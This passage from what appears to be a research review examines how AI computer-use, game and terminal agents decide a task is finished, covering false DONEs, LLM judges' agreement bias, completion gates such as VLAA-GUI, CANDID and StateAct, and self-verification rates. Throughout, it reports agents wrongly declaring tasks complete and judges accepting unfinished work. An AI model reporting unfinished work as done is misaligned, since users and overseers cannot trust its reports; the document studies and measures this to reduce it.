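A wrong acceptance has no such limit. After a later failure, the supervisor compares the current screen with the screen on which it accepted the earlier subgoal. This can reveal progress the agent has lost, but not progress it never made, because the earlier screen doesn't show that progress either. When the supervisor rewrites the plan, it also treats accepted subgoals as finished. It can recover only if it notices from the current screen that something is missing, or if the executor happens to complete the missing step while working on the original task.

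Such errors add up over a plan. The planning prompt recommends three or four subgoals, and in a plan of four the supervisor judges the first three. If each acceptance had a 90% chance of being right (an invented figure) and the errors were independent, all three would be right in 73% of runs. With ten subgoals, all nine acceptances would be right in 39% of runs.

### Whether the subgoal judge helps

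Ashok and colleagues don't report how often the judge was right. The closest evidence is their comparison of three versions of the agent, all running on the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B. The first has the full supervisor. In the second, the supervisor only writes a hint after each failed attempt at the whole task, so there are no subgoals to judge. The third has no supervisor. They compared these versions under nine combinations of other settings in each of three games, counting a win when the version with the full supervisor completed more tasks.

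| Game | Full supervisor against none | Full supervisor against hints only |
|---|---|---|
| Deja Vu 2 | 2 wins, 2 ties, 5 losses | 1 win, 6 ties, 2 losses |
| Harvest Moon 3 | 8 wins, 1 tie, 0 losses | 4 wins, 2 ties, 3 losses |
| Zelda: Oracle of Seasons | 9 wins, 0 ties, 0 losses | 5 wins, 0 ties, 4 losses |
| Total | 19 wins, 3 ties, 5 losses | 10 wins, 8 ties, 9 losses |

The full supervisor usually beat an executor working alone, but it did no better than hints alone, so retrying with a hint seems to account for most of the benefit. The comparison can't isolate the effect of judging subgoals, because the full version also adds planning, the check for lost progress and plan revision. A good plan could have helped while wrong judgments cancelled the gain. The researchers also ran each combination only once, and a single task changes the completion rate by two to three percentage points.

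A simpler method gave a small gain. After each button press, the model describes in one sentence what changed on the screen, and it keeps the last five descriptions. This raised task completion from 21.8% to 25.4%, averaged over all combinations.

The paper's failure analysis doesn't isolate the judge either. Ashok and colleagues used Claude Code to sort the failed runs of Gemini 3.6 Flash and checked some of the labels by hand. They report problems with perception and alignment, badly timed interactions, repeated action sequences, poor coordination between the two roles, and missing knowledge of the game's rules. A wrong subgoal judgment could have caused either the repetition or the poor coordination.

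### What a wrong judgment does later in the run

Two runs from VideoGameBench show both kinds of error. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the runs show how the errors happen, but not how often current models make them.

In the shooter Doom II, Gemini 2.0 Flash cleared the first room but kept firing at a dead enemy that it took to be alive. It ran out of ammunition and never left the room. Zhang and colleagues had told the agent in the prompt that enemies that aren't moving are probably dead, but also that a shot without effect had probably missed and that it should adjust its aim. A shot at a dead enemy has no effect either, so the second instruction may have kept the agent firing.

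The opposite error occurred in The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening, where the player must talk to a man in the first house and get a shield from him before leaving. GPT-4o stood next to the man and pressed the button for talking, but no dialogue appeared. At step 309, its notes still contained the right test, which was to confirm that it had the shield before leaving. It later tried to leave without applying this test, wrongly believing that it had spoken to him.

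The game doesn't let the player leave the house after skipping the conversation, but this feedback is hard to interpret. All the models in the study also had trouble leaving because they kept pressing "down" without first lining up with the door. An agent that can't get out may therefore have skipped the conversation or be standing in the wrong place, and each problem needs a different fix.

In longer games, an error may surface much later. *FlashAdventure* (2025) is a benchmark of 34 browser-based adventure games, in which the player might question a suspect early on and prove them innocent near the end. Human players averaged 251 steps between making such an observation and being able to act on it. The paper's agent, COAST, collects clues, turns them into subtasks and tries to solve them. It removes a subtask from its list of candidates once it counts it as solved. If the subtask wasn't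 actually solved, COAST won't try it again unless it happens to propose it in a different form.

### Layers of judgment in Pokémon

Ashok and colleagues also built an agent to play whole Pokémon games, in which the judgments depend on one another. A strategist keeps a tree of long-term goals, such as winning each of the eight gym badges, and gives a supervisor one short task at a time. The supervisor judges each subgoal from the screens before and after an action and from any text that appeared. After working through its plan, the supervisor decides whether the short task is complete and sends the strategist a written report.

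The strategist then decides whether the long-term goal has been achieved. It is instructed to answer yes only if the report or its own notes clearly show this. But it doesn't see the frames from the episode, so if the supervisor wrongly reports that a character has handed over an item, the strategist has little evidence to contradict the report.

The agent can also judge correctly that a subgoal is complete and later forget it. In Pokémon Red, the agent chose its first Pokémon, won a battle, walked to the next city, picked up a parcel and returned to the laboratory to deliver it. There it got stuck repeatedly trying to choose a first Pokémon, although it already had one. Ashok and colleagues attribute this to a failure of its long-term memory. GPT-4o made a similar mistake in VideoGameBench's run of Pokémon Crystal, where it overwrote its notes and forgot that it had a Pokémon and an errand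 to run.

AI agents have finished Pokémon games, but with more help. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue in a public livestream. According to Zhang and colleagues, the agent had special tools for navigation and memory, its developer updated the software several times during the run, and it sometimes received direct instructions. Viewers marked its progress by hand. The run therefore provides little evidence of how well the model could judge for itself which parts of the game it had completed.

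### Practice that the agent grades itself

Wrong judgments can do more lasting damage if a model is trained on them. Ashok and colleagues tested a method in which Gemma-4-31B proposes tasks from a screen and tries each one up to five times. It judges its own success from a description of the run and the last eight frames. It then practises the tasks it judged complete, from slightly altered starting positions, and the researchers fine-tune it on the practice runs it judges successful.

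The training lowered the agent's average completion rate on the benchmark's own tasks from 40.7% to 22.6%, and its completion rate in Pokémon Crystal from 36% to 4%. Ashok and colleagues suspect that the agent could not accurately judge whether it had completed the practice tasks, and that failed runs therefore entered the training data as examples to imitate.

They did not test this explanation. Across eight training games, the model judged that it had completed 1,032 of the 1,889 tasks it proposed (55%). Tasks that an agent invents have no hidden check, so the number of correct judgments is unknown. In the first Deja Vu game, the model accepted 70% of its own tasks as complete, while no model completed more than 22% of the benchmark's tasks in Deja Vu. The model may have accepted unfinished tasks, but the invented tasks may also have been easier, and the agent had five attempts at each.

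Performance also fell more in games the agent had not practised, which Ashok and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting. Training on correct examples from too narrow a range of situations could cause this too. To separate the two causes, researchers could repeat the training on tasks with a hidden check and keep only the runs that pass it.

### Declaring a whole game finished

*FlashAdventure* comes closest to a desktop benchmark. Its agents control the mouse and keyboard and can declare the task finished with a "finish" action. The limit is 1,000 steps.

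The design may still leave the agent little to decide. In the paper's formal description, the agent can observe a success signal at the end of an episode. If it sees this signal before it calls finish, it only has to report a success that the game has already signaled. Many of these games also end in an obvious way, such as when the player escapes from a locked room.

The main results give success rates, completed milestones and average numbers of steps, but not how often agents called finish or whether they were right to. Several agents, including GPT-4o in a framework called Cradle, averaged exactly 1,000 steps, which is possible only if they used the whole budget in every game. Either they never called finish or the software did not end the run when they did, so a false DONE did not cut any of their runs short.

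Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 992.4 steps and completed none of the games, so at least one of its runs ended early without success. This could have been a false DONE, but some games, such as the dating simulations, stop after a fixed number of days, so the game itself may have ended the run.

COAST had the best success rate, completing two of the 34 games (5.9%). At that rate, even an agent with only a moderate tendency to claim success would be wrong almost every time it did so. For example, if an agent completed 5.9% of its games and otherwise stopped like the one in the first section's constructed example, only about 6.5% of its DONEs would be correct.

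After each run, a separate judge agent takes over the game to see how far the player got. It has the milestones and can act in the game to check them. In a Sherlock Holmes game, for example, it can open the detective's notebook to see how many suspects the player has found. It usually checks the milestones in order and stops at the first the player has not reached. The judge's verdicts matched people's in 94% of 300 samples, but were less reliable when it had to count several items at once.

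This figure doesn't measure how well a player could judge its own progress. The player doesn't have the list of milestones, and each check uses some of its steps. The judge starts after the run ends, so it can explore without affecting the player's score.

### What carries over from computer use

Agents in GameWorld, VideoGameBench and the GameBoyWorlds tasks have no way to declare a whole game finished, so these can't be used to measure the rate of false or missed DONEs for a whole game. *FlashAdventure*'s main results don't give this rate either, so the best available evidence comes from computer use and simulated homes.

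The kinds of errors agents make probably carry over. In Zelda, for example, GPT-4o mistook an attempted conversation for a completed one. The same model often both acts and judges, so it may misread a screen the same way twice. In this respect, the supervisor in GameBoyWorlds is less independent than a judge running on a different model.

The rates are much less likely to carry over, partly because the agents in *FlashAdventure* succeeded far less often than current agents do on short desktop tasks. Games also tend to show success more clearly than office programs do. A player who wins a gym badge sees a message about it, whereas a spreadsheet shows no message when its last cell is correct. An agent might therefore recognise the end of a game more reliably than the end of an office task, even if it often misjudges the steps in between.

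The harm from carrying on varies more in games than on a desktop. Opening a menu in a turn-based game is usually harmless. Firing another shot to make sure that an enemy is dead uses up ammunition, and in a real-time game an agent can lose a life just by waiting.

DONE would still be easier to measure in games than on desktops. The Game Boy emulator that Ashok and colleagues used always produces the same result from the same saved state and button presses. Researchers could therefore return to the moment when an agent issued DONE and let it continue, to see whether it would have reached the goal. GameWorld would need a DONE action for the agent and runs that don't end when the target is reached. Its evaluator already reads the game variables after every step, so it could then record false DONEs, missed DONEs and termination lag in the same runs.

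## Making DONE pass a test: success criteria, judges and repeated sampling

In GameBoyWorlds, the supervisor checks the screen for itself before accepting a subgoal as complete. Several groups have added a similar check before the final DONE of a desktop or web agent. The agent still proposes DONE, but a completion gate decides whether the run ends. The gate can compare the screen with a list of success criteria, consult a judge, or sample the same model several times to see whether it keeps choosing DONE.

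### How VLAA-GUI tests a DONE

*Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes VLAA-GUI, a desktop agent whose proposed DONE must pass two tests. The first is a self-check. At the start of the run, the main model (the Manager) turns the instruction into one to three criteria that it can check on the screen. If a requirement isn't directly visible, the Manager rewrites it as something that is, such as "report.pdf appears in the file list". If the task names an exact value, such as a font size or a colour code, the Manager must later cite that value as it appears on the screen or in a program's output.

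The criteria describe the final state and leave the route open. An agent that has finished its planned steps can therefore still find a criterion unmet. At each step *t*, the Manager goes through its *K* criteria and applies the rule

Gate(*b*<sub>t</sub>) = DONE if all *K* criteria hold and the screen is stable, and CONTINUE otherwise.

Here *b*<sub>t</sub> stands for all the information available to the Manager, which consists of the instruction, the history, the current screenshot and any tool results. The Manager also looks for a specific visible effect after each action. A toggled setting should have a new label, and an export should produce a new file or a success message. If nothing has changed, the Manager waits and looks again, because the screenshot may be out of date.

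The Manager's instructions also require it to issue DONE as soon as all the criteria hold, without extra clean-up, which should reduce missed DONEs.

The self-check passes too early if the Manager left a requirement off its list. VLAA-GUI therefore sends each proposed DONE to a judge, which reads the original instruction, the current screenshot and the recent history. The prompt tells the judge to be "extremely strict" and to err toward rejecting finished work rather than accepting unfinished work. The judge must find direct evidence for every requirement, including visible confirmation of any save, send or export. For example, if the task specifies #00FF00, a shade that looks like the right green is not enough.

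The judge returns a verdict, a short reason and any missing steps. If it accepts the DONE but also lists missing steps or uses a phrase such as "not sure", the software changes the verdict to a rejection. The reason for a rejection goes into the history that the Manager reads at the next step, and the run continues.

The judge is a separate call to the same model that acts as the Manager, with a lower temperature so that its answers vary less. Because they share a model, the second test is not fully independent of the first, as in GameBoyWorlds.

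### A slide number and two rejected DONEs

In one OSWorld task, the user wanted a presentation's barely visible slide numbers changed to red. The Manager changed the colour on one master slide, which sets the format for the slides based on it, and proposed DONE. The judge rejected the proposal because the number on the screen was still grey and the file was unsaved.

The Manager then called VLAA-GUI's search tool, which returned a short tutorial with instructions to repeat the change for each master slide if the presentation used more than one. The Manager found a second master slide it had missed, changed both and proposed DONE again. The judge found that the colour was now right but rejected the DONE because the file was unsaved. After the Manager pressed Ctrl+S, the judge accepted.

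The first rejection clearly stopped a false DONE. The Manager could tell from the rejection alone that its change hadn't worked, but it learned why from the tutorial. Whether the second DONE was also false depends on the hidden check. OSWorld saves open files itself before it evaluates some tasks. If this is one of them, the second rejection added a few steps and didn't affect the score, but a user who closed the program without saving would have lost the work.

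### What the planner gained and cost

Han and colleagues ran VLAA-GUI on 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks with and without the two tests, which they call the Completeness-Aware Planner. They report the number of false DONEs, *F*, and the share of DONEs that were correct, *π*. The number of correct DONEs is therefore *Fπ*/(1 − *π*). Subtracting the correct and false DONEs from 361 gives the number of runs that ended without a DONE, either because the budget ran out or because the agent declared FAIL. Each cell below gives the figure without the planner, then with it. The last two columns are approximate.

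| Model and step budget | Success rate | False DONEs | Correct DONEs | Runs without a DONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15 | 61.6% → 64.1% | 73 → 63 | 216 → 226 | 72 → 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 | 68.5% → 71.1% | 98 → 86 | 239 → 250 | 24 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 100 | 68.8% → 71.7% | 105 → 91 | 240 → 252 | 16 → 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 | 54.5% → 43.2% | 63 → 28 | 194 → 150 | 104 → 183 |
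| Gemini 3 Flash, 50 | 66.0% → 63.1% | 97 → 72 | 233 → 212 | 31 → 77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 100 | 67.3% → 68.8% | 102 → 100 | 236 → 237 | 23 → 24 |

With Sonnet 4.6, the planner hardly changed how often the agent issued DONE. At every budget, false DONEs fell by 10 to 14 and correct ones rose by about as many. Rejections are meant to work this way, with the agent repairing the result and proposing DONE again.

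With Gemini 3 Flash and 50 steps, false DONEs fell by 25, but correct ones fell by about 21, and 46 more runs ended without a DONE. The success rate dropped by 2.86 points, which is about ten tasks rather than 21, so about 11 more runs probably succeeded without a DONE. Some of these could be correct FAILs on infeasible tasks, but the rest would be missed DONEs that the planner caused. At 15 steps the loss was much larger. Han and colleagues explain that the planner's checks use up steps, and that Gemini 3 Flash already needs more steps than Sonnet to complete a task.

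At 100 steps, the planner raised Gemini's success rate by 1.43 points but removed only two false DONEs. Han and colleagues give no measure of variation between runs. When Lee and Choi repeated OSWorld runs with smaller models, the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 2.2 points, so Gemini's gain could be due to chance. Sonnet's gains of 2.5 to 2.9 points at all three budgets are more convincing.

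Even with the planner and 100 steps, 91.9% of Sonnet's failed tasks and 86.2% of Gemini's ended in a false DONE. For each model, more than a quarter of all DONEs were wrong.

The planner helped more on WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark of 154 Windows tasks, where it raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 51.3% to 60.4% at 50 steps and from 51.3% to 61.0% at 100. Most of the 50-step gain came from office tasks, where success rose from 11.6% to 32.6%, while media and utility tasks got slightly worse. Han and colleagues don't give false DONE counts for Windows, so part of the gain may have come from having explicit criteria to work towards rather than from rejected DONEs.

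The planner also requires many more model calls. On a fixed set of 60 OSWorld tasks, adding it to a basic version of the agent increased the average number of actions per task from 17 to 27 and the number of model calls from 28 to at least 89. The score rose from 65.1% to 67.2%, or about one task. The full system, with web search and a module that interrupts repeated actions, scored 77.2% with only 47 calls per task. As in the slide-number case, a rejection is probably more useful when the agent has a way to find out what to do next.

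### Agreement bias

The judge stopped only 14 false DONEs out of 105 despite its strict instructions, probably because of what Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call agreement bias in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. Multimodal models that judge an agent's work tend to accept it even when it is flawed, and they produce reasoning that justifies the acceptance.

The judges saw each of about 1,300 runs as a series of screenshots and actions and rated it a success, partial success or failure. The comparison counts partial success as failure. A Gemini 2.5 Flash agent produced the runs on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 web tasks, and succeeded in 47% of its runs. UI-TARS-1.5, a small model trained to operate interfaces, produced the runs on OSWorld and succeeded in 22%.

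| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Successes accepted with the remedy | Failures caught with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 42% | 94% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 40% | 92% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 88% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 92% | 53% | 91% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% | 85% | 87% |

Without the remedy, most of these judges accepted nearly every success and about half of the failures. In one example, an agent asked to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind searches for it, clicks the first result and puts it in the cart. The agent never compares prices or checks out, but the judge accepts the run because each step looks reasonable.

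The judges did not receive the agent's reasoning, so the agent's claims can't fully explain the bias. A plausible sequence of actions seems to be enough to cause it. The bias also appeared when the agent and the judge came from different model families, so using another company's model as the judge doesn't remove it.

The judge's strength matters more. On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 63% of the failures in runs by the older Gemini 2.0 Flash and 47% of those in its own runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught only 28% of the newer model's failures. In VLAA-GUI, the judge and the agent are always equally strong because the same model fills both roles.

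The judges also caught a smaller share of failures in short OSWorld runs, averaging 41% in runs of up to ten steps and 89% in runs of more than 30. A long failed run has usually gone visibly wrong, for example because the agent kept opening irrelevant programs. A premature DONE often ends a short, orderly run, where these judges are weakest.

### Why voting and confidence scores don't help

Taking the majority of several answers, a common way to make a model more reliable, works only if each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. On failed VisualWebArena runs, a single answer from the judge was right 48% of the time. Taking the most frequent of eight answers raised the share of failures caught there only from 47% to 48%, and on OSWorld the share fell from 63% to 62%.

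Confidence scores did no better. The judge gave 74% of runs a score in the top tenth of the scale, so successes and failures had the same score, and an evaluator could not separate them by learning which scores usually go with success. Andrade and colleagues also tried 28 ways of wording the scale, and the judges favoured high scores with all of them. Limiting the judge to "success" or "failure" made the bias worse, apparently because it removed "partial success", a milder way to reject a run.

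### Describing the task before seeing the run

The proposed remedy splits the judgment into two calls. In the first call, the judge receives only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how people usually do such a task. In the second, it receives the run and judges it against its own description. If the task is to find the cheapest product, the description would probably mention sorting by price, which makes the missing sort easier to notice.

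The description helps much more when the judge writes it before seeing the run. When Andrade and colleagues asked for the description and the verdict in one call, the judge caught 49% of the VisualWebArena failures, compared with 47% without a description. When they split the request into two calls, it caught 71%. They explain that a judge that can already see the run tends to write a description that fits it.

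*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* likewise finds that a model that writes the success criteria and scores the run in a single call tailors the criteria to what the agent did. Its verifier therefore writes the criteria from the task alone. It must also avoid "phantom criteria", requirements not stated in the task. In a completion gate, a phantom criterion could block a correct DONE indefinitely.

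That verifier wrongly accepted between 1% and 8% of failed web runs, compared with at least 45% for one older judge and at least 22% for another. The paper attributes the improvement to the verifier's combination of design choices, but the standard versions of the three judges also run on different models. Because the verifier scores every screenshot against every criterion, running it at every proposed DONE would cause a noticeable delay.

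The two-call method also makes a judge reject more successful runs. On VisualWebArena, the share of successful runs that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted fell from 90% to 84%. Some of these rejections were reasonable. If an agent clicks the first product without comparing prices and it happens to be the cheapest, the run passes the hidden check, but the two-call judge may reject it.

The agent failed most of its OSWorld tasks, so the judge's acceptance of a run was weak evidence of success. With a single call, the judge accepted 97% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones, so only about 43% of the runs it accepted were successes. With two calls, that share rises to about 58%.

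Newer models have not removed the problem. In *VeriCUA*, a single-call judge running on Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted 27.9% of failed OSWorld runs and 15.4% of failed runs on AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark. It also rejected a quarter of the successful OSWorld runs. On ScienceBoard, a harder set of tasks in scientific programs, more than half of the runs it accepted had failed.

### When the judge's rejection goes back to the agent

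Andrade and colleagues also used the judge to check the agent's stop action, which it either accepted or answered with written feedback for another attempt.

| Agent and benchmark | No judge | Single-call judge | Two-call judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash on VisualWebArena | 45.0% | 46.1% | 54.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld | 21.7% | 23.4% | 24.9% |

The single-call judge had little effect because it rarely rejected flawed work. On VisualWebArena, it approved flawed work in 30% of all tasks. The two-call judge wrongly rejected correct work in 7.4% of tasks, but the agent nearly always succeeded anyway, and only 0.8% of tasks turned from success to failure.

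In a harmless case, the agent gave the right answer after clicking the first item it saw. The judge required a proper search and then a visit to the item's page, and the agent gave the same answer each time. In a harmful case, the user would have accepted an offer in either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the judge required the cheapest across both states, and the agent ran out of steps while trying to compare them.

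Feedback also helped macOS agents in *Are We Done Yet?* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026). Sumyk and Kosovan wrote 30 tasks for each of 42 built-in programs, 1,260 in total, and had people label whether the agents completed them. A judge saw only the task and the final screenshot. If it decided the task was unfinished, the agent received the judge's explanation and tried once more from the current state.

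Five models judged three agents, and their verdicts matched the human labels in 52% to 73% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate overall, at 69% to 73%. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many failures a judge lets through. If an agent succeeds in 60% of its tasks, a judge that accepts everything is right 60% of the time but catches no failures.

Even so, the agents' success rates rose by 27% on average after the retry. This is a relative gain, so an agent that started at 40% would reach about 51%. Some of the gain may come from trying again, because Sumyk and Kosovan compare the retry with the first attempt and not with a retry without an explanation.

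### Small models often repeat the rejected DONE

The feedback in these experiments works only if the agent can respond to criticism with a different action. Lee and Choi tested this with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and a verifier based on VLAA-GUI's judge. When the verifier rejected a DONE, the software replaced it with a short wait. The next prompt included the reason for the rejection and an instruction not to stop until the missing evidence was visible.

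The agent proposed DONE again after 73.4% of rejections and failed after 75.9% of them. The success rate fell slightly, from 35.31% to 34.22%, a difference small enough to be chance. Asking the model for written guidance on its progress before every action did no better, at 33.30% in a single run.

The verifier was also far too lenient. The agent proposed DONE in 229 tasks, and the verifier accepted it in 208, including 95 that had failed. Agreement bias is a likely cause, because the small model judged its own work.

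These two weaknesses reinforce each other. Suppose a judge catches a false DONE 70% of the time, and the agent proposes the same DONE three times without changing anything. If the verdicts were independent, the judge would reject all three only 34% of the time, and the false DONE would get through the other 66%. Verdicts on the same screen are probably similar, so the real effect would be smaller, but an agent that keeps asking still benefits when the judge is inconsistent.

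Lee and Choi adapted VLAA-GUI's judge but left out the list of criteria, the search tool and the rest of the system. Their result therefore applies to written rejection on its own, not to VLAA-GUI as a whole.

### Requiring unanimous agreement

Lee and Choi instead propose CANDID, which resamples the agent's action rather than asking the model to explain or understand its mistake. When the agent proposes DONE, the software samples four more actions from the same model with the same screenshot and history. If all the valid samples are DONE, the run ends. If any is a different action, such as a click or a wait, the software removes every DONE from the set and carries out the remaining action, or has the model choose if several remain.

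For the unsent email described earlier, one of the four extra samples was also DONE, and the other three were clicks on the Send button. The software discarded both DONEs, and the model picked one of the clicks, writing that earlier attempts had probably missed the button. Discarding DONE kept the model from choosing it again, which it could have done after a written rejection.

Requiring unanimity has a much stronger effect than requiring a majority. If each of the four extra samples is DONE with probability *d*, independently of the others, the unanimous rule accepts the proposal with probability *d*<sup>4</sup>. A majority of five, counting the original proposal, needs only two of the extra samples to be DONE.

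| Probability of DONE per sample | Accepted by majority | Accepted by unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 97% | 41% |
| 0.95 | over 99% | 81% |

If a model is biased towards stopping, DONE usually wins a majority vote, for the same reason that voting failed to correct the judges. The unanimous rule blocks DONE if even one sample disagrees. But in the last row, it blocks about one proposal in five even though the model almost always chooses DONE. If the task is already complete, the agent then has to carry on and may spoil the result.

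The measured effect on OpenCUA-7B was similar. Majority voting redirected 5.5% of its proposed DONEs to another action, and the unanimous rule redirected 49.9%.

### False DONEs and exhausted budgets

The table gives Lee and Choi's results on 361 OSWorld tasks. The counts are averages over repeated runs where available, and a few runs may fall into both of the last two columns.

| Model and method | Success rate | False DONEs | Exhausted budgets |
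|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-7B, 100 steps, no gate | 26.1% | 241 | 19 |
| OpenCUA-7B, majority | 27.2% | 232 | 29 |
| OpenCUA-7B, unanimous | 30.6% | 172 | 65 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, 50 steps, no gate | 35.3% | 97 | 135 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, unanimous with loop recovery | 38.8% | 105 | 117 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, extra samples at every step | 23.5% | 44 | 239 |

For OpenCUA, the unanimous rule removed about 70 false DONEs. Successes rose by about 16 and runs that exhausted their budget rose by about 45, so most of the prevented false DONEs became runs that failed without a claim of success. Assuming every success ended in a DONE, the share of DONEs that were correct rose from about 28% to 39%.

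The Qwen agent also used CANDID's second module, which detects repeated actions and forces a different one. The success rate rose by 3.5 points, but so did the number of false DONEs, because some runs that would have looped until the budget ran out now ended with the agent wrongly declaring DONE. On the same assumption, about 57% of DONEs were right both before and after, so a user would see more completed tasks but have no more reason to trust a given DONE.

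The agent that sampled alternatives at every step, rather than only when it proposed DONE or got stuck, had the fewest false DONEs but by far the lowest success rate, so false DONEs alone are a poor basis for comparing these agents.

OSWorld gives zero both to a false DONE and to a run that exhausts its budget without meeting the goal, but a user may see them very differently. Suppose that a correct DONE is worth *V*, a false one is worth −*F*, and a run without a DONE is worth nothing. The unanimous rule on OpenCUA is then an improvement because it gives more correct DONEs and fewer false ones, as does VLAA-GUI's planner with Sonnet 4.6. With Gemini 3 Flash and 50 steps, the planner removed 25 false DONEs and 21 correct ones, so it helps only if 25*F* > 21*V*, i.e. if *F* is more than 84% of *V*. At 15 steps, *F* would have to be about 1.3 times *V*. This could easily be true of a payment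 or a legal form, but probably not of a change to a slide's colour.

The unanimous rule is also a weak test of completion. On 269 Qwen tasks, its precision was 56.7%, and it would have been 49% if the rule had accepted every proposed DONE. Its specificity, the share of failed tasks in which it rejected DONE, was only 26.3%, though this was higher than the written verifier's 15.2%. It replaced at least one DONE with another action in 85 of the 269 tasks, and only 18 of those 85 succeeded. Lee and Choi describe it as a conservative filter and not a reliable verifier.

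### Why model strength changes which test works

A written rejection helps only if the judge notices the fault, the agent finds a better action, and enough steps remain to carry it out. Sonnet 4.6 seems to have met these conditions often enough for rejections to help, even with a limit of 15 steps. Gemini 3 Flash often ran out of steps. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which acted as both judge and agent, usually failed before the step limit mattered, because as judge it accepted most false DONEs and as agent it repeated most of the DONEs it had rejected.

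UI-TARS-1.5-7B is smaller than the Qwen model in total size, but its success rate on OSWorld rose from 21.7% to 24.9% when a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge wrote the feedback. Lee and Choi's negative result may therefore be due as much to the weak judge as to the weak agent. They could test this by keeping Qwen as the agent and having a stronger model write the rejections, but that would conflict with their aim of running the whole agent on local hardware.

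Sumyk and Kosovan found that the weakest agents gained most from feedback, which seems to contradict Lee and Choi. But weaker agents have more failures to repair, and the same improvement is a larger percentage of a low starting rate. In most of Sumyk and Kosovan's tests, the judge was also a different model from the agent.

The unanimous rule works only if the model's samples sometimes disagree. In a preliminary test, all the samples agreed on DONE in 40.8% of cases for OpenCUA-7B, 78.2% for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and 88.2% for the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. When Qwen3-VL-8B's samples did disagree, the alternatives were nearly always of the same type, so Lee and Choi didn't use the rule with that model. The model completes only about a third of its tasks, so agreement among its samples reflects a habit of stopping rather than good judgment.

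A frontier model might also choose the same action in nearly every sample, in which case the rule would have almost no effect. Han and colleagues tested only proprietary models and Lee and Choi only small open ones, so neither study settles this. Sampling also can't reveal a fault that the screen and the history don't show, such as an edit missing from the saved file. All five samples may then be DONE, and a strict judge given the same screen may accept that DONE too.

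## Checking files, databases and the live machine before accepting DONE

Some verifiers read files, databases and settings before accepting a task as complete, to catch faults that the screen doesn't show.

### What a screenshot leaves out

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet cell that shows the total 1,240. The cell may hold the formula =SUM(B2:B6) or only the typed number, and both look the same in a screenshot. If the user later corrects the value in B3, only the formula updates the total. If the task was to add a formula and the agent typed the number, its DONE is false. A few lines of code that open the file and print the cell's content show which one it holds.

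A formula and a typed number can look identical in a screenshot, so any rule that uses only the screenshot must give both the same verdict. That verdict is wrong for one of them, even with a better vision model. An agent could click on a cell to reveal its formula, but it would have to click on every cell that matters, while one short program can read them all.

### StateAct's finish gate

StateAct is a desktop system whose main agent works mostly through code. On OSWorld 2.0, the main agent handed work to a mouse-and-keyboard subagent in only 28 of 108 tasks. When it calls finish, StateAct's version of DONE, a separate finish gate starts with an empty history.

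The gate receives the instruction word for word and can run shell commands, read files and query web pages. It never receives the agent's messages, plan or reasons for finishing, so the agent's account can't influence its decision. It also has to find the real deliverable itself. If the only evidence is in a side file that the agent created, the gate rejects the DONE.

In one task, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A copy in the Downloads folder contained all 14, but the calendar's data store contained only eight. The gate reported the discrepancy and sent the agent back to work, which it can do up to three times.

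Yang and colleagues compared the gate's final verdicts with the hidden check, using Claude Opus 4.8:

| | Task succeeded | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gate accepted | 28 | 68 |
| Gate rejected | 1 | 8 |
| Agent never called finish | 0 | 3 |

Only 28 of the 96 DONEs the gate accepted (29%) were correct, though many of the other 68 tasks were partly complete, since missing any checkpoint counts as failure. If the gate had accepted all 105 final results, 28% would have been correct, so a user learns almost nothing from its final verdict.

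Most of the gate's value must therefore come from the repairs it prompts. It sent the agent back in 28 tasks, and six of these ended in success. In at least 13 of the others, it later accepted work that was still wrong. Without the gate, StateAct's success rate fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, a difference of four tasks, and its partial credit from 61.6% to 57.5%.

Yang and colleagues explain that the gate catches structural faults, such as a missing file, an unsaved edit or a result in the wrong place, but rarely catches wrong values. If the agent misreads a source document and enters the wrong figure, the gate tends to misread it the same way. They reviewed the 79 failed tasks and attributed 38 to wrong values or misread instructions and only 14 to faults the gate should have caught. Most of the rest involved audio, video, real-time interaction or ambiguous instructions.

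The gate does sometimes catch a wrong value. In a task with 40 sales leads, it worked out every lead's status from the sources and found that the agent had taken one from an outdated record. The agent then corrected it using a newer email. A second reading can help when the agent has overlooked something, but not when both readings are based on the same misunderstanding.

### How well terminal agents check their own work

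Terminal agents work by typing commands, so they can read files and run tests at any time. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether that access is enough to make the agents' own checks reliable, using ten agents on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1.

For each run, three language models identified the earliest point at which the agent had a complete solution, right or wrong. The researchers replayed the run up to that point and applied the hidden check. They then compared its result with the result of the agent's own first round of checks.

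The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of runs. When a check indicated an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and only 51.5% of the solutions that passed were right. The agents repaired 49.4% of the errors they detected.

| Agent | First solutions that were right | Wrong solutions exposed | Passes that were right | Detected errors repaired |
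|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 55.8% | 67.9% |
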